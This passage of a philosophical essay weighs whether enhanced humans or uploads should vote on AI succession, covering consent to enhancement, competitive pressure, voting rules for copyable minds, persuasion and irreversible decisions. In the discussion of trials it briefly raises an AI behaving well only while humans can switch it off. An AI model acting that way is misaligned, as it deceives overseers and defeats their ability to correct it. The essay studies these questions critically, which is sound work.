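Who has to agree matters more. Under the Dutch procedure, patients can cancel a self-binding directive once a doctor finds them competent, and an enhanced Ines would pass that test easily. The Russian's document was stronger because his wife had to consent to cancelling it. A veto on succession would be hardest to repeal if both unenhanced people and the earlier selves had to agree to the repeal, and if unenhanced guards were in charge of the archive.

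The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* would still want some version of the person to be able to edit the arrangement. Unless someone can amend the veto, it will eventually forbid the wrong things, but it won't restrain enhanced people if they can amend it alone. Requiring the earlier and later selves to amend it together, after a delay, would partly solve both problems. But either self could then block a needed repair, and if they disagreed for long enough, the enhanced self might act without permission.

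### What a veto could stop

A veto is most useful against irreversible acts, provided the earlier selves can use it beforehand. They could veto launching probes to other stars or switching on a successor AI, and if the veto was a mistake, humanity could ask again later. But earlier selves stored in an archive can't physically stop a launch, so the people running the launch sites and data centres would have to obey them.

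The veto protects less against persuasion, because the earlier self has to hear the enhanced self's case for AI succession to judge it, and she may find it as persuasive as anyone else would.

A personal veto wouldn't stop enhanced people from becoming the majority, because anyone eager for enhancement could choose not to set one up. If the law required everyone to set one up before their first enhancement, and gave their earlier vote priority on succession, the growing number of enhanced people would matter less. The law would still leave out people whose parents had edited them as embryos, since they have no unenhanced earlier self. Copies of an upload share one earlier self, so a thousand of them could reasonably get a single veto.

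If enhanced people want to rewrite the safeguards, a veto can force them to get someone else's agreement and to wait. That protection lasts only as long as they keep accepting the rule. It also depends on the first Ines having chosen freely, which is doubtful if her employer drafted the contract or she needed the drug to keep her job.

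## Keeping enhancement voluntary

Ines's school has never told its teachers to take the memory drug. But most of her colleagues take it, the head gives the best classes to those who do, and parents have started asking which teachers are on it. If Ines signs a consent form, nobody has forced her, but she might have refused if refusing would not have put her at a disadvantage at work.

### What a free choice requires

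Voluntary enhancement requires four things, adapted from the rules for medical research. Ines needs information about what the drug does, including how it changes users' values. She needs a real option to refuse, so an unenhanced life must still be available and worth living. Neither her employer nor the state may penalise her for refusing. She also needs a way out if she regrets starting, which is never available to someone whose parents had them edited as an embryo.

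Many people seem to care about being able to stop an enhancement's effects. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports a survey of Americans about brain chips that would help healthy people process information faster. Fifty-nine per cent said widespread use would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. The survey covered 10,260 adults (Vanian, 2022, *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*).

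These conditions protect Ines's right to refuse enhancement but don't entitle her to it, so regulators could limit the number of places without making the scheme less voluntary.

Consenting to her own treatment is also different from consenting to live among enhanced people, which nobody does individually. When her colleagues take the drug, parents expect more of every teacher. In the Pew survey, 20 per cent wanted a chip for themselves, but 56 per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society and only 13 per cent thought it would be good. If the 20 per cent went ahead, they would each have consented, but many others would be living in a society they hadn't agreed to. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) add that someone may want less inequality overall and still choose a technology for their own family that increases it. Individual choices therefore don't show what people would accept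 as a group. That requires a collective decision, such as a vote on which enhancements to permit, where even those who don't consent to the outcome have had a say.

### Consenting to new preferences

Even a careful consent form may leave out what Ines most needs to know. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't rationally choose some experiences in the usual way, because those experiences change both what people know and what they want.

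Paul's argument starts from a standard account of rational choice, in which a person estimates how good and how likely each possible outcome is, then picks the option with the best average outcome. When a choice depends on what a life would feel like, Paul thinks people estimate that life's value by imagining it, which they can do only if they have had similar experiences. Nobody can imagine being a vampire well enough to put a value on it, and she thinks the same is true of having a first child, so the person can't complete the calculation. The experience may also change the preferences they would use to judge it. Someone who is disgusted by the idea of drinking blood might love it as a vampire, and it isn't clear which reaction should count.

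Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like, good or bad. Bykvist (2015), in a review that shares the book's title, *Transformative Experience*, replies that many normal people, himself included, don't care about such discoveries. Curiosity about her own future would also be a poor reason for a deliberator to enhance, since it wouldn't justify risking everybody else's.

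Other critics think people can learn enough from those who have gone first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't put into words, and looking seems perfectly rational. Villiger's survey of the debate, also titled *Transformative Experience* (2024), cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than those about familiar ones.

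These replies weaken the argument from ignorance, but Bykvist thinks the real difficulty is the change in people's deepest values. That seems right for enhancement. Ines may learn from other users' reports that she will probably be glad she took the drug, but not whether she has reason to want it now.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would have her weigh the preferences of her past, present and future selves. To simplify, suppose the present Ines rates the change −50 and her future self would rate it +30. With equal weights the total is −20, and she should refuse. If her future self counts double, because she will live with the result for longer, the total is +10 and she should accept. The method makes the disagreement clear, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

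Small steps may make consent easier. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big decisions through reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether each step could then be rational even if making the whole change at once could not. Staged enhancement fits this advice if Ines's consent form compares each new stage with her original state as well as her current one.

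Doctors face a similar question with psychedelic therapy, which can change a patient's values and personality. Villiger reports that some ethicists doubt whether patients can give informed consent to it. Others think patients can if the consent process is more thorough, and point out that nobody raises this doubt about psychotherapy, which can also transform people. One possible difference is that psychotherapy usually works slowly, so patients have time to notice the changes and stop. The same reasoning favours enhancements that take effect gradually, with consent requested again along the way.

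Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral philosophy, asks whether people who improved their minds to reflect on ethics would still trust the judgement of the person they had become. He imagines an ideal setting in which someone could run altered copies of themselves, read the copies' reports, and let one of the copies choose their values if they trusted the experiment. But they would have to decide how to set up the experiment and when to trust it, and he doubts that any neutral procedure could settle this for them. Some people reasonably keep a few convictions throughout, while others leave nearly everything open.

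If Gloor is right, two people could read the same facts about a drug and make opposite choices without either misunderstanding them. His question also differs from Paul's, since Ines might expect to enjoy life on the drug and still not want the person she became to decide about AI succession. Officials should therefore ask her to consent separately to the treatment and to letting her later self vote in her place.

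### When refusing costs too much

Competition can undermine consent even when everyone fully understands the drug. Suppose teachers compete for jobs, and the drug's only benefit is to help them outdo one another. As an illustration, let *p* be the share of a teacher's rivals who take it. A teacher who takes the drug gains 10(1 − *p*) points over the rivals who don't, but loses 4 points to side effects and worry. A teacher who refuses loses 10*p* points to the rivals who take it.

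| Other teachers on the drug | Ines takes it | Ines refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | 0 |
| Half | +1 | −5 |
| All | −4 | −10 |

Ines is always 6 points better off taking the drug, and so is every other teacher. If they all take it, the advantage vanishes and each ends up at −4, instead of the 0 they would have had if nobody had started.

Her incentive to take the drug is the same in every row, but refusing leaves her further behind as more of her colleagues take it. Refusing leaves her life unchanged when nobody else takes the drug, but puts her 10 points behind when everyone else does. Suppose a teacher who falls 5 points behind can't keep a permanent job. Refusing then stops being a real option once half her colleagues are on the drug, even though nobody has threatened her.

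A few enthusiasts could start the race. Suppose the first teacher to take the drug gains only 3 points, because schools still organise their work around ordinary memories, while a lone refuser still loses 10. The drug's drawbacks amount to 4 points, so at first it isn't worth taking. If *p* is the share of teachers on the drug, taking it beats refusing by 7*p* − 1 points, which is positive once more than one teacher in seven is on it. If 15 per cent take it because they like it, everyone else has a reason to follow, including teachers who would have voted to keep it out of schools.

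Many enhancements would also bring benefits that don't depend on rank. If universal use improved education enough to give everyone another 5 points, teachers in the first game would score +1 instead of −4. Society might then be right to welcome the drug, but Ines would still be 6 points worse off refusing it than taking it.

### How strongly people respond to one another

Surveys suggest that other people's use of enhancement drugs affects the decision to take them, but only modestly. *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 2,877 German students. Each read about a student who was considering a memory drug before an exam. The details were randomly varied, including how many of her friends used such drugs. Participants then rated how willing they would be to take the drug in her position,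 from 0 to 9.

Willingness was 29 per cent higher when half her friends used the drugs than when none did, and 32 per cent higher when all of them did. But the average answer was only about 1, so these increases were less than half a point, and 65 per cent of students firmly refused. Strong criticism from the people around her reduced willingness by 29 per cent.

Meyer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 6,823 Americans. They asked how likely people were to use gene editing, embryo selection or exam coaching to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. They told some participants that one in ten people in their position used the service, and others that nine in ten did. The higher figure raised the average stated likelihood of using it by 5 percentage points for embryo selection and 4 for the other two. The effect was about the same for coaching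 as for genetic technology, so it may have been ordinary conformity.

Neither experiment put anyone's job at risk, and that risk matters most in the teachers' game. People do expect pressure if a powerful enhancement becomes common. In the Pew survey, 78 per cent didn't want a brain chip, but 60 per cent thought most people would feel pressure to get one if the chips became widespread.

Evidence from schools and universities is suggestive but weaker:

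- *The Use of Prescription Drugs, Recreational Drugs, and “Soft Enhancers*” reports that 58 per cent of Swiss secondary students who felt more pressure at school had used at least one substance to improve their thinking, compared with 50 per cent of those who felt little or none. The pressure may not have caused the difference.
- In *Swiss University Students’ Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement*, 56 per cent agreed that such drugs might raise the standards universities expect.
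- *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement* lists a fear of being disadvantaged among the main reasons German students gave for taking prescription or illegal drugs to enhance their performance.
- *Prescribing Practices, Motivations, and Behaviors Contributing to Prescription Stimulant Misuse* found that 51 of 256 medical students who weren't taking prescription stimulants had been offered them.

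Employers could apply pressure more directly. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a review, describes a survey of 80 British students in which only one agreed that people in jobs such as flying planes or practising medicine might have a moral duty to enhance themselves. But existing drugs do little for healthy people, so an airline loses almost nothing by leaving the choice to its pilots. Opinion might change if a safe drug halved the number of crashes.

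### Taking competition out of the choice

If people enhance themselves mainly to keep up with others, one remedy is to stop their income and influence from depending on enhancement. Paul Christiano has proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, because he wants people to work out what they value without competition shaping the answer. Pausing competition would achieve this, but people would have to halt any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He would instead have trustworthy AI systems compete on people's behalf, earning money for them, defending them and preserving their share of resources while they deliberated at their own speed. Once people knew what they wanted, they would tell the AI systems how to use that share.

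Ines could then stay unenhanced without becoming poorer or less influential. In the first game, if this protection cut the advantage at stake from 10 points to 3, she would be 1 point better off refusing the drug, no matter how many colleagues took it, and the race wouldn't start.

Christiano admits that some competition would be hard to separate from deliberation. People talk to each other to win as well as to learn, and a protected income wouldn't shield Ines from a brilliant campaign to persuade her. People would also have to settle their shares before enhancement had produced clear winners. Two people who don't yet know which of them will be more powerful have good reason to promise each other fair treatment, but if they negotiate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, one may be far ahead before they agree.

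The proposal also relies on AI systems that can run much of the economy and keep everyone safe. Humanity would have to trust these systems with a great deal of power before deciding whether AI should succeed it.

Wei Dai replied that competition may be why human reasoning has got as far as it has. Today's standards of argument came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest or because other societies feared falling behind. People also argue partly to show off their intelligence and loyalty. Dai doesn't know what would motivate people to think, or stop their standards from drifting as fashions in clothing do, if AI systems took over the contest for wealth and status.

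Christiano shares some of this concern. He describes competition as an important check on people's thinking, and finds it a bit scary to rely on people to correct their mistakes without it. But he sees little evidence that societies get permanently stuck. Dai guessed that humanity could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed the loss at about 20 per cent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid. As one compromise, he suggests keeping safer kinds of rivalry, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

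Competition between communities corrects some errors better than others. A community that rejected sound medicine would suffer for it and might notice why, but one that was wrong about whether machines have experiences could still prosper, especially if the mistake made it quicker to hand work over to them. So Dai's argument supports some rivalry, but it is a weak reason to make Ines choose between the drug and her job.

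### Who volunteers first

Even without pressure, the first people to enhance themselves wouldn't be representative of humanity. In the Pew survey, 20 per cent of men but only 6 per cent of women thought widespread brain chips would be good for society. The figure was 20 per cent among people with low religious commitment and 7 per cent among those with high commitment.

Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, asked 1,438 Singaporeans the American survey's questions about genetic services and coaching. On average, people without a religion said they were 59 per cent likely to use gene editing, compared with 44 per cent for those with one. People in richer households averaged 57 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those in poorer ones. In the American survey, people with a degree were more interested in gene editing than those without, but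 in Singapore the difference was not significant.

These surveys didn't cover AI succession. But if the people most eager to volunteer already lean towards it, a voluntary scheme could produce an enhanced group that favours succession more than the general public does, even before the treatment changed anyone's values.

Suppose 300 people in a population of 1,000 favour succession. If 30 per cent of them volunteer for enhancement, but only 10 per cent of the other 700 do, the volunteers will include 90 supporters and 70 opponents. Succession would then have 56 per cent support among enhanced people, even though nobody had changed their mind.

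If everyone had one vote, support across the population would still be 30 per cent. The tilt matters when enhancement brings extra power. If the 160 volunteers became uploads and each made enough copies to cast ten votes, support would rise to 45 per cent, and with a hundred votes each it would reach 55 per cent. Officials could create a similar effect by giving review panel seats mainly to the cleverest people.

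**A lottery among volunteers** wouldn't correct this, though it would stop rich people from buying the first places. If regulators drew 80 of the 160 names at random, they would expect 45 supporters and 35 opponents, so supporters would still make up 56 per cent. Inviting people at random from the whole population wouldn't correct it either if opponents were still more likely to decline.

**Quotas by viewpoint** would make the enhanced group match the population's views. Regulators could accept all 70 opponents and only 30 of the 90 supporters. This can work on a small scale. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, chose its roughly 100 members partly by how concerned they were about climate change. But once people knew about the quota, supporters of succession could claim to be opponents to improve their chances. Recording everyone's views years earlier would make this harder, but would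 give the state a register of opinions that it might misuse. The 70 willing opponents might also be unusual among opponents, most of whom had refused enhancement.

**Compensation for refusing** offsets the pressure to enhance, but the right amount is hard to set. If every other teacher took the drug, Ines would get −4 by joining them and −10 by refusing. A payment of 6 points would make the two options equally attractive. Restoring what she had before the race began would take 10 points, but refusing would then be 4 points better than taking the drug, so the payment would push her to refuse. Cash would also appeal most to people who needed it, and since richer people already seem keener on enhancement, the rich could make up an even larger share of the enhanced group.

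It might be fairer to protect everyone's job and political influence, and to use quotas only where enhanced people would hold unusual power, such as on review panels. Most people could then choose whether to be enhanced without declaring a view on succession.

### What willing volunteers could still do

Protecting the right to refuse would slow the growth of an enhanced majority, since people would no longer enhance themselves only to keep up. But a majority could still form if enough people wanted enhancement, and today's reluctance to enhance may not last. Meyer and colleagues recall a 1969 poll in which most Americans objected to IVF. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, over 60 per cent supported it and said they would consider using it. Requiring consent also wouldn't limit copying, since an upload could make a thousand copies of itself and every one might be glad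 to exist.

Keeping enhancement voluntary does very little to protect people from persuasion, because even if Ines declines a drug, she will still live among enhanced people who argue better than she does. It does nothing to prevent irreversible acts, since someone who chose enhancement can launch a probe to another star as easily as someone who was forced into it.

A firm right to refuse would stop enhanced people from forcing others to join them. But if enhanced people became the majority, they would also be paying most of the compensation and guaranteeing the protected jobs, and they could repeal both without changing that right. Ines would then have to choose between the drug and her job again, though her consent form would be unchanged.

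## Whether the safeguards together stop the enhanced from deciding

Each safeguard leaves the enhanced at least one way to decide about AI succession, but the safeguards might cover one another's gaps if humanity used them all at once. The following scheme is a reconstruction that combines the earlier proposals and adds a voting rule.

1. People agree on the rules before enhancement spreads.
2. Anyone may apply for an enhancement, which has to pass its stage checks. Refusing one costs nobody their job or their vote.
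3. Voters belong to one of two rolls, enhanced or unenhanced. AI succession needs a two-thirds majority on each.
4. If both rolls approve, a panel of earlier selves can delay the decision for a century.
5. Any other act that nobody could undo needs the same approval, and so does any change to these rules.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, explain why rival camps might accept such rules early on, using the example of AI that could settle disputed questions impartially. Before the AI gives its answers, each camp expects to be proved right, so both have a reason to make it accurate. Supporters and opponents of succession might likewise both expect people who think more clearly to agree with them. Once the first thousand enhanced people had announced their views, whichever camp they disagreed with would want to back out.

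The two rolls remove one of the hardest choices about reversal. If everyone voted together, regulators might have to either take Ines off her drug before the vote or bar her from voting. With separate rolls, she can keep both the drug and her vote, because no number of enhanced voters can outvote the unenhanced.

### Votes for minds that can be copied

Suppose instead that everyone shared one electoral roll and every mind had a vote. If uploads doubled their number every year, as in the earlier examples, a million of them would grow to outnumber ten billion people within 14 years.

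Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or change the principle of one person, one vote. Both options have serious drawbacks. A participant in *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a LessWrong discussion of societies of uploads ("ems"), expects rich people to want copies of themselves. Giving every copy a vote would mean severely restricting legal copying, while denying copies the vote would leave most of the population unable to vote.

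As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people who copy themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. They test the idea by asking whether we would accept such rules for ordinary humans. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit births, perhaps by setting quotas or making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones. So it need not be prejudice to apply similar rules to uploads, even if they have the same moral status as everyone else.

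Vote-sharing would hold the million uploads to a million votes, about 0.01 per cent of the total, however often they copied themselves. But after 500 years two copies might have as little in common as strangers, yet each would have half a vote or less, while every child of an ordinary couple would have a whole one. Another option is to give enhanced and unenhanced people half the votes each, permanently, so that neither group could increase its share by copying or by having large families.

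Separate two-thirds majorities have much the same effect, since each roll has to agree whatever its size. Within the enhanced roll, however, a faction of uploads could still outvote its opponents by copying itself. Members of that roll would therefore still have to share votes with their copies, and someone would have to stop them from creating new minds that aren't copies of anyone.

### Where the safeguards undermine one another

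Freedom to choose enhancement can shrink the unenhanced roll. If a roll of a million people lost 1 per cent a year, with no replacements, about 6,600 would remain after five centuries, and just over 2,200 of them could block a decision for the whole of humanity.

They would also be an unusual 2,200, because the people most open to succession might already have moved to the other roll. Voters on the unenhanced roll could, as a group, become more hostile to succession while the rest of humanity became more open to it.

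Earlier selves could make up for some of the loss if everyone stored a snapshot before leaving the unenhanced roll. The archive would grow as the living group shrank, and it would include the curious people who had left. But a snapshot can only be revived as an upload, so a purist might not count it as unenhanced.

Staging causes a different problem by blurring the line between the rolls. After 30 stages there would be 31 levels of people. A society at stage ten would probably think of stage one as ordinary, as people today think of spectacles, and might move everyone at that level to the unenhanced roll. If later generations kept doing this, both rolls would eventually consist of enhanced people.

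Fixing the line at the starting point prevents this, but then someone whose memory is 10% better has to vote alongside minds that can barely talk to her. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that modestly augmented people wouldn't pose a major "human alignment" problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us. If that's right, people at the first one or two stages could safely stay on the unenhanced roll, as long as the line then stopped moving.

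### Guarding the launch sites and the rules

Enhanced people who lost a vote could launch probes to other stars anyway. If they had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding each year, they would probably succeed at some point in a 10,000-year reflection, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 63 per cent. Keeping the total risk below 5 per cent would require a yearly chance of no more than about one in 200,000.

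Unenhanced guards may not be able to stop a launch, because enhanced people could hide it in ways the guards wouldn't recognise. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems they call "treaty bots" could enforce agreements between parties who don't trust each other. The less capable party could design the system, and the more capable party could inspect and accept it. That makes it harder for the more capable party to hide a function in it.

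In this case, unenhanced people would write the program that guards the launch sites, and enhanced people would check it. The method fails if unenhanced people can't write a program capable enough for the job. It also gives AI a great deal of power before the vote on succession.

The rules need similar protection. Requiring both rolls to approve any amendment stops an enhanced majority from rewriting the rules legally, but it doesn't rule out a coup. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions were as frequent in digital time as they have been in human time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal human lifespan. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a 10,000-year reflection would last ten million years, and even the century's delay would last 100,000. The US Constitution is less than 250 years old. A speed limit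 on uploads might therefore do more to preserve the rules than any clause in them.

### How long unenhanced voters would hold out

Suppose 70 per cent of unenhanced people oppose succession at first, and 1 per cent of the remaining opponents change their minds each year. Opposition then falls to a third after about 74 years (0.7 × 0.99⁷⁴ ≈ 0.33), giving succession its two-thirds majority. These figures are only illustrative, but 74 years is less than 1 per cent of a 10,000-year reflection.

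Slowing persuasion down doesn't help much over such a long time. If opponents changed their minds at half that rate, support would reach the threshold after about 148 years. If the rate stayed the same but the threshold were a 90 per cent majority, it would take about 194 years.

Whether anyone changes back matters much more. If 0.6 per cent of supporters became opponents each year, opposition would level off at 37.5 per cent and the proposal would never pass. A permanent team of enhanced people arguing against succession might therefore protect the vote better than a higher threshold.

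We can't tell from these figures whether the enhanced are teaching people or manipulating them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2,500 BCE. Good arguments can take a very long time to sink in when the listener lacks the background, so honest learning might also produce a gradual change over 74 years.

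Officials could check for manipulation partly by looking at who changes their mind. Ines originally opposed succession because she thought machines had no experiences, so good evidence that they do should move people like her, but not people who oppose succession out of loyalty to humanity. If both groups converted at the same rate, something other than the evidence would probably be responsible. Officials should also suspect manipulation if the evidence for machine experiences weakened, for example because the leading theory of machine consciousness collapsed, and conversions still continued at 1 per cent a year.

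Asking the converts whether they approve of the change is less useful, as it was with Ines. In a discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, one commenter guesses that only about 10 per cent of this kind of approval reflects a change the earlier person would have endorsed.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to AI with extreme powers of persuasion through special interfaces, guardian AIs, and restrictions on using these powers until better defences exist. The same limits could apply to enhanced persuaders. They would matter most against ideas so potent that people who merely consider them are likely to adopt them. Forethought compares these ideas to black holes, because they are then hard to dislodge. People could adopt such an idea after hearing it once, and the opposing team's reply would come too late.

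### A refusal can wait, but approval is final

Voters who reject succession can consider it again later, but if they approve it, they may never get another chance to decide. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a student who trains for more than ten years to become a doctor, then finds out in the first month of work that they hate it, but can still do something else. If people sent out machines to turn the whole universe into pure happiness because more happiness sounded good, nobody would be left to realise that it wasn't what they had wanted.

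Supporters of succession therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on the strength of their arguments, because they need to win only one vote. Suppose opinion fluctuates enough to give a 0.5 per cent chance of approval each year, independently of other years. Over 1,000 years, the chance of at least one approval is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

The table compares some remedies, keeping the same 0.5 per cent chance at each vote.

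| Rule | Chance of approval within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly votes, one approval needed | 99% | Practically certain |
| One vote a century, one approval needed | 5% | 39% |
| Yearly votes, confirmed by a second vote 25 years later | 2% | 22% |
| Yearly votes, confirmed after 25 years and again after 50 | About 0.01% | About 0.1% |

Confirmation would do little harm if succession were the right choice. If each generation had an 80 per cent chance of approving it, there would be a 51 per cent chance that the first three generations all did. If they did not, a long reflection would leave time for many more attempts.

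But these remedies protect against accidents rather than trends. In the example of gradual persuasion, opposition on the unenhanced roll falls to a third after 74 years, 26 per cent by the first confirming vote and 20 per cent by the second. Each generation would confirm the decision by a larger margin than the last. To guard against a trend, at least one of the votes has to come from people the trend hasn't affected, and earlier selves are the most obvious candidates.

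Trials would give voters better evidence than arguments can. For example, an AI civilisation might run one island for 50 years, with a fixed supply of energy and computers. The same commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* favours taking small steps like this, seeing what happens, and then deliberating about what to do next.

A trial on Earth would be easier to end than one in space. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly become much larger than societies without it. Even a successful trial would leave some doubt, because an AI might behave well only while humans could switch it off.

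### Letting enhanced people stop but not steer

Yudkowsky built a similar caution into his scheme, which made it easier for humanity's distant future selves to stop an action than to steer people towards one.

Suppose there's an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to prevent them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

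He thinks agreement should be easier to counter than to create. The strength of a preference matters as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

Enhanced people are the nearest real equivalent to those distant selves, so the rule suggests letting them advise and block, but not approve. Separate two-thirds majorities already achieve most of this, because just over a third of the voters on either roll can block succession. The remaining difference is that, under the stricter rule, unenhanced people would decide when to vote and which successor to consider, while enhanced people would give evidence and then say only whether they objected.

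Enhanced people could stop a proposed successor without convincing anyone else if they discovered that it would suffer in ways nobody else could understand. But if they discovered that it would be wonderful in ways nobody else could understand, they would have to keep explaining until the unenhanced agreed. Blocking is deliberately easier than approving because a mistaken block can be lifted later.

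By blocking proposals, enhanced people could still greatly influence which successor humanity got, but they couldn't force humanity to accept one. If they rejected nine out of ten proposed successors, they would in effect have chosen the tenth, unless unenhanced voters rejected that one too.

What counts as stopping something also matters. If humanity were keeping AI systems in painful servitude, enhanced people who tried to end the servitude would be trying to stop a harm, even though the vote on succession treats the present arrangement as the default. They should be able to object to the servitude without also choosing who governs the future.

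### The case for letting the enhanced decide

Leaving approval to unenhanced people also influences the answer, since they may prefer a human future only because they're used to one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

One study asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those other customers, 58 per cent chose to keep their service and 6 per cent chose the more reliable one. The same bias towards the status quo could favour succession after a long trial, since people who had grown up under AI rule might be just as reluctant to go back.

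Under Bostrom and Ord's test, someone who thinks that more intelligent deliberators would reach a worse verdict should ask whether slightly less intelligent deliberators would reach a better one. If not, they are claiming that human intelligence happens to be at the best level for judging succession, and they need to explain why.

Bostrom and Ord consider several possible explanations. Evolution may have found the best ratio of heart size to body size, but it selected for reproduction in a very different environment, not for wise decisions about the distant future. Adapting schools and laws to cleverer people would be expensive, but the cost would come only once and the benefits would last.

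Risk is the most serious explanation when a decision is permanent. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. They add that greater intelligence might help people notice and prevent other dangers.

They also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a chemical gets into the water and impairs everyone's reasoning, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before it arrived. It would be absurd to poison the water again to stop the deliberators from becoming cleverer. But if it's good to let them become cleverer, it's hard to see why enhancing them directly would be bad.

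This is a strong argument against excluding people with modest enhancements. It's weaker for minds far above the human range, and Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes. They also assume the treatment is medically safe, but the worry about Ines was that her drug had an unmeasured effect on her attachments.

The test also works better for abilities than for values. Someone who judges the future by how much they now care about humanity will think it worse if people care either much more or much less, because their present values are the standard they're using. This explanation is a reasonable reply to the charge of bias, but a defender of slavery in 1700 could have given it too.

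The most serious objection to the scheme is that enhanced people may understand more. If they knew something about machine minds that nobody else could grasp, ignoring them could cause the mistake that the reflection is meant to prevent. Unenhanced voters can in theory revisit a refusal, but if only a few thousand committed opponents stayed on the unenhanced roll, they might refuse forever and lock humanity into its present form. One compromise would be to let a large enhanced majority require a reversible trial, even if the unenhanced voted against it.

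The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go much further and hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. The blogger wants these AIs to reflect philosophically and revise their values as they do. Bentham's Bulldog is right that a mind with fixed values couldn't learn much about ethics. But telling moral learning from value drift is already difficult with Ines and would be at least as difficult with an AI. Handing over most important decisions would also bring about much of AI succession before anyone had voted on it.

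### Whether people who reflect would agree

The cost of excluding enhanced people depends on whether everyone would eventually reach the same conclusions. Forethought considers the hopeful possibility that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to promote it. In that case it would hardly matter who voted, and even a dictator would have a good chance of producing a very good future. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of its essay believed this.

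Forethought doesn't expect people to keep agreeing about what to pursue as they gain power. People agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. For example, someone who wants people to have more pleasure and someone who wants them to get what they desire would both support better hospitals. With enough power they would want different things, and the first might create a state of uniform bliss in which people had few desires left to satisfy.

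Today's agreement also comes after very little reflection. With more reflection, people's views could diverge widely, just as two people who start walking from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Enhancement would increase the divergence, because some people would stay basically human while others uploaded and changed themselves into many different forms.

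Forethought thinks this problem arises whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem so alien that people aren't moved by it, or avoid learning it. If there aren't, people have to settle many details for themselves, such as which experiences are best and how to weigh one good against another, and there is little reason to expect them all to agree.

It describes three possibilities, which have different implications for succession:

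- **Almost nobody converges.** Enhanced and unenhanced people would each be voting for their own values, and neither group could claim to have found the answer for everyone.
- **Humans converge with one another, but not with AI.** This is the strongest case for keeping the future in human hands. Enhanced people could help to decide, provided they were still similar enough to other humans to converge with them.
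- **Many humans and AI systems converge.** AI successors might then come to share humanity's considered values, so succession would be less of a loss. Excluding enhanced people would mostly waste time.

Forethought finds the middle possibility less plausible than it first appears, which is a problem for opponents of succession. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same view. Agreement would require something stronger, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and this would probably lead AI systems toward that view too. Forethought recommends acting mainly as if the third possibility were true, because in that case the future would be worth more and people could do more to improve it. Even then, convergence would need good conditions, and a bad early decision could permanently prevent them.

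If people don't converge, they might still agree to divide the future. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a fairly conventional utopia, while a smaller group wants to create as much well-being as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Shulman and Bostrom similarly imagine giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans can, and the rest to humans. Such minds could create so much wealth that even 0.01 per cent might make humans very rich.

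A ballot that offered only yes or no to succession would leave out these bargains, so voters should also be able to choose a divided future. Forethought warns, however, that one side might extort concessions by threatening to create things the other finds terrible, and that two groups that both want as many resources as possible may have little to trade.

Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge would be to stop one side from trampling the other after the deal. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the deal. But this would mean mass-producing minds to support a cause, and whoever designed them could choose a different one.
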